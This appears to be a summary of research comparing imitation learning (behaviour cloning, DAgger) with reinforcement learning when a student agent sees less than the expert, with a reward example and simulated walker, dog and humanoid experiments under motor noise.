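If transitions are random, a longer memory may not help the student. Suppose the environment draws a new state at random at every step, and the expert has a different action for each state. Earlier observations then carry no information about the current state, so the student misreads it at a constant rate. Its chance of departing from the expert at some point grows like δH. Reinforcement learning from observations is easy here, because each step is a separate small problem. The proof is about how closely a student can match the expert's behaviour, not how much reward it loses.

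The loss can arise, for example, when "left" gives a reward of 1 in state A, "right" gives 1 in state B, the opposite choice gives 0, and a third action gives 0.8 in both states. The expert never uses the third action, because it always knows the state. A student that cannot tell A from B copies "left" half the time and "right" half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. An agent that learns from its own rewards finds the third action and gets 0.8. The loss ends if the state stays fixed, because the student soon identifies it, but recurs if the state keeps changing at random.

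The experiments used three simulated tasks with image input and deterministic physics: a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. They compared reinforcement learning with two ways of copying an expert. In behaviour cloning, the student learns from recordings of the expert. In DAgger, the student acts and the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. DAgger reached the best final performance on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning kept up only on the walker, and its errors grew sharply as episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps.

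The researchers then added random noise to the humanoid's and the dog's motors, with standard deviations of up to 0.3. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased. Giving the student four images instead of two made training longer and did not help DAgger, but it sometimes helped reinforcement learning. These results agree with the theory, though the theory does not explain everything. By one measure, the last few images left out the most information for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance.

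When the target environment had motor noise of 0.2, some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at that level. The gain was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. An expert that has learned to allow for errors in its movements probably acts more alike in similar states, so confusing two of them does the student less harm. The advantage disappeared when the target environment had no motor noise.

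The images in these tasks already reveal most of the state. Copying an expert works much less well when the agent must act to find something out. An expert that knows what is behind every door has no reason to open one and look, so a student that imitates it does not learn to look.
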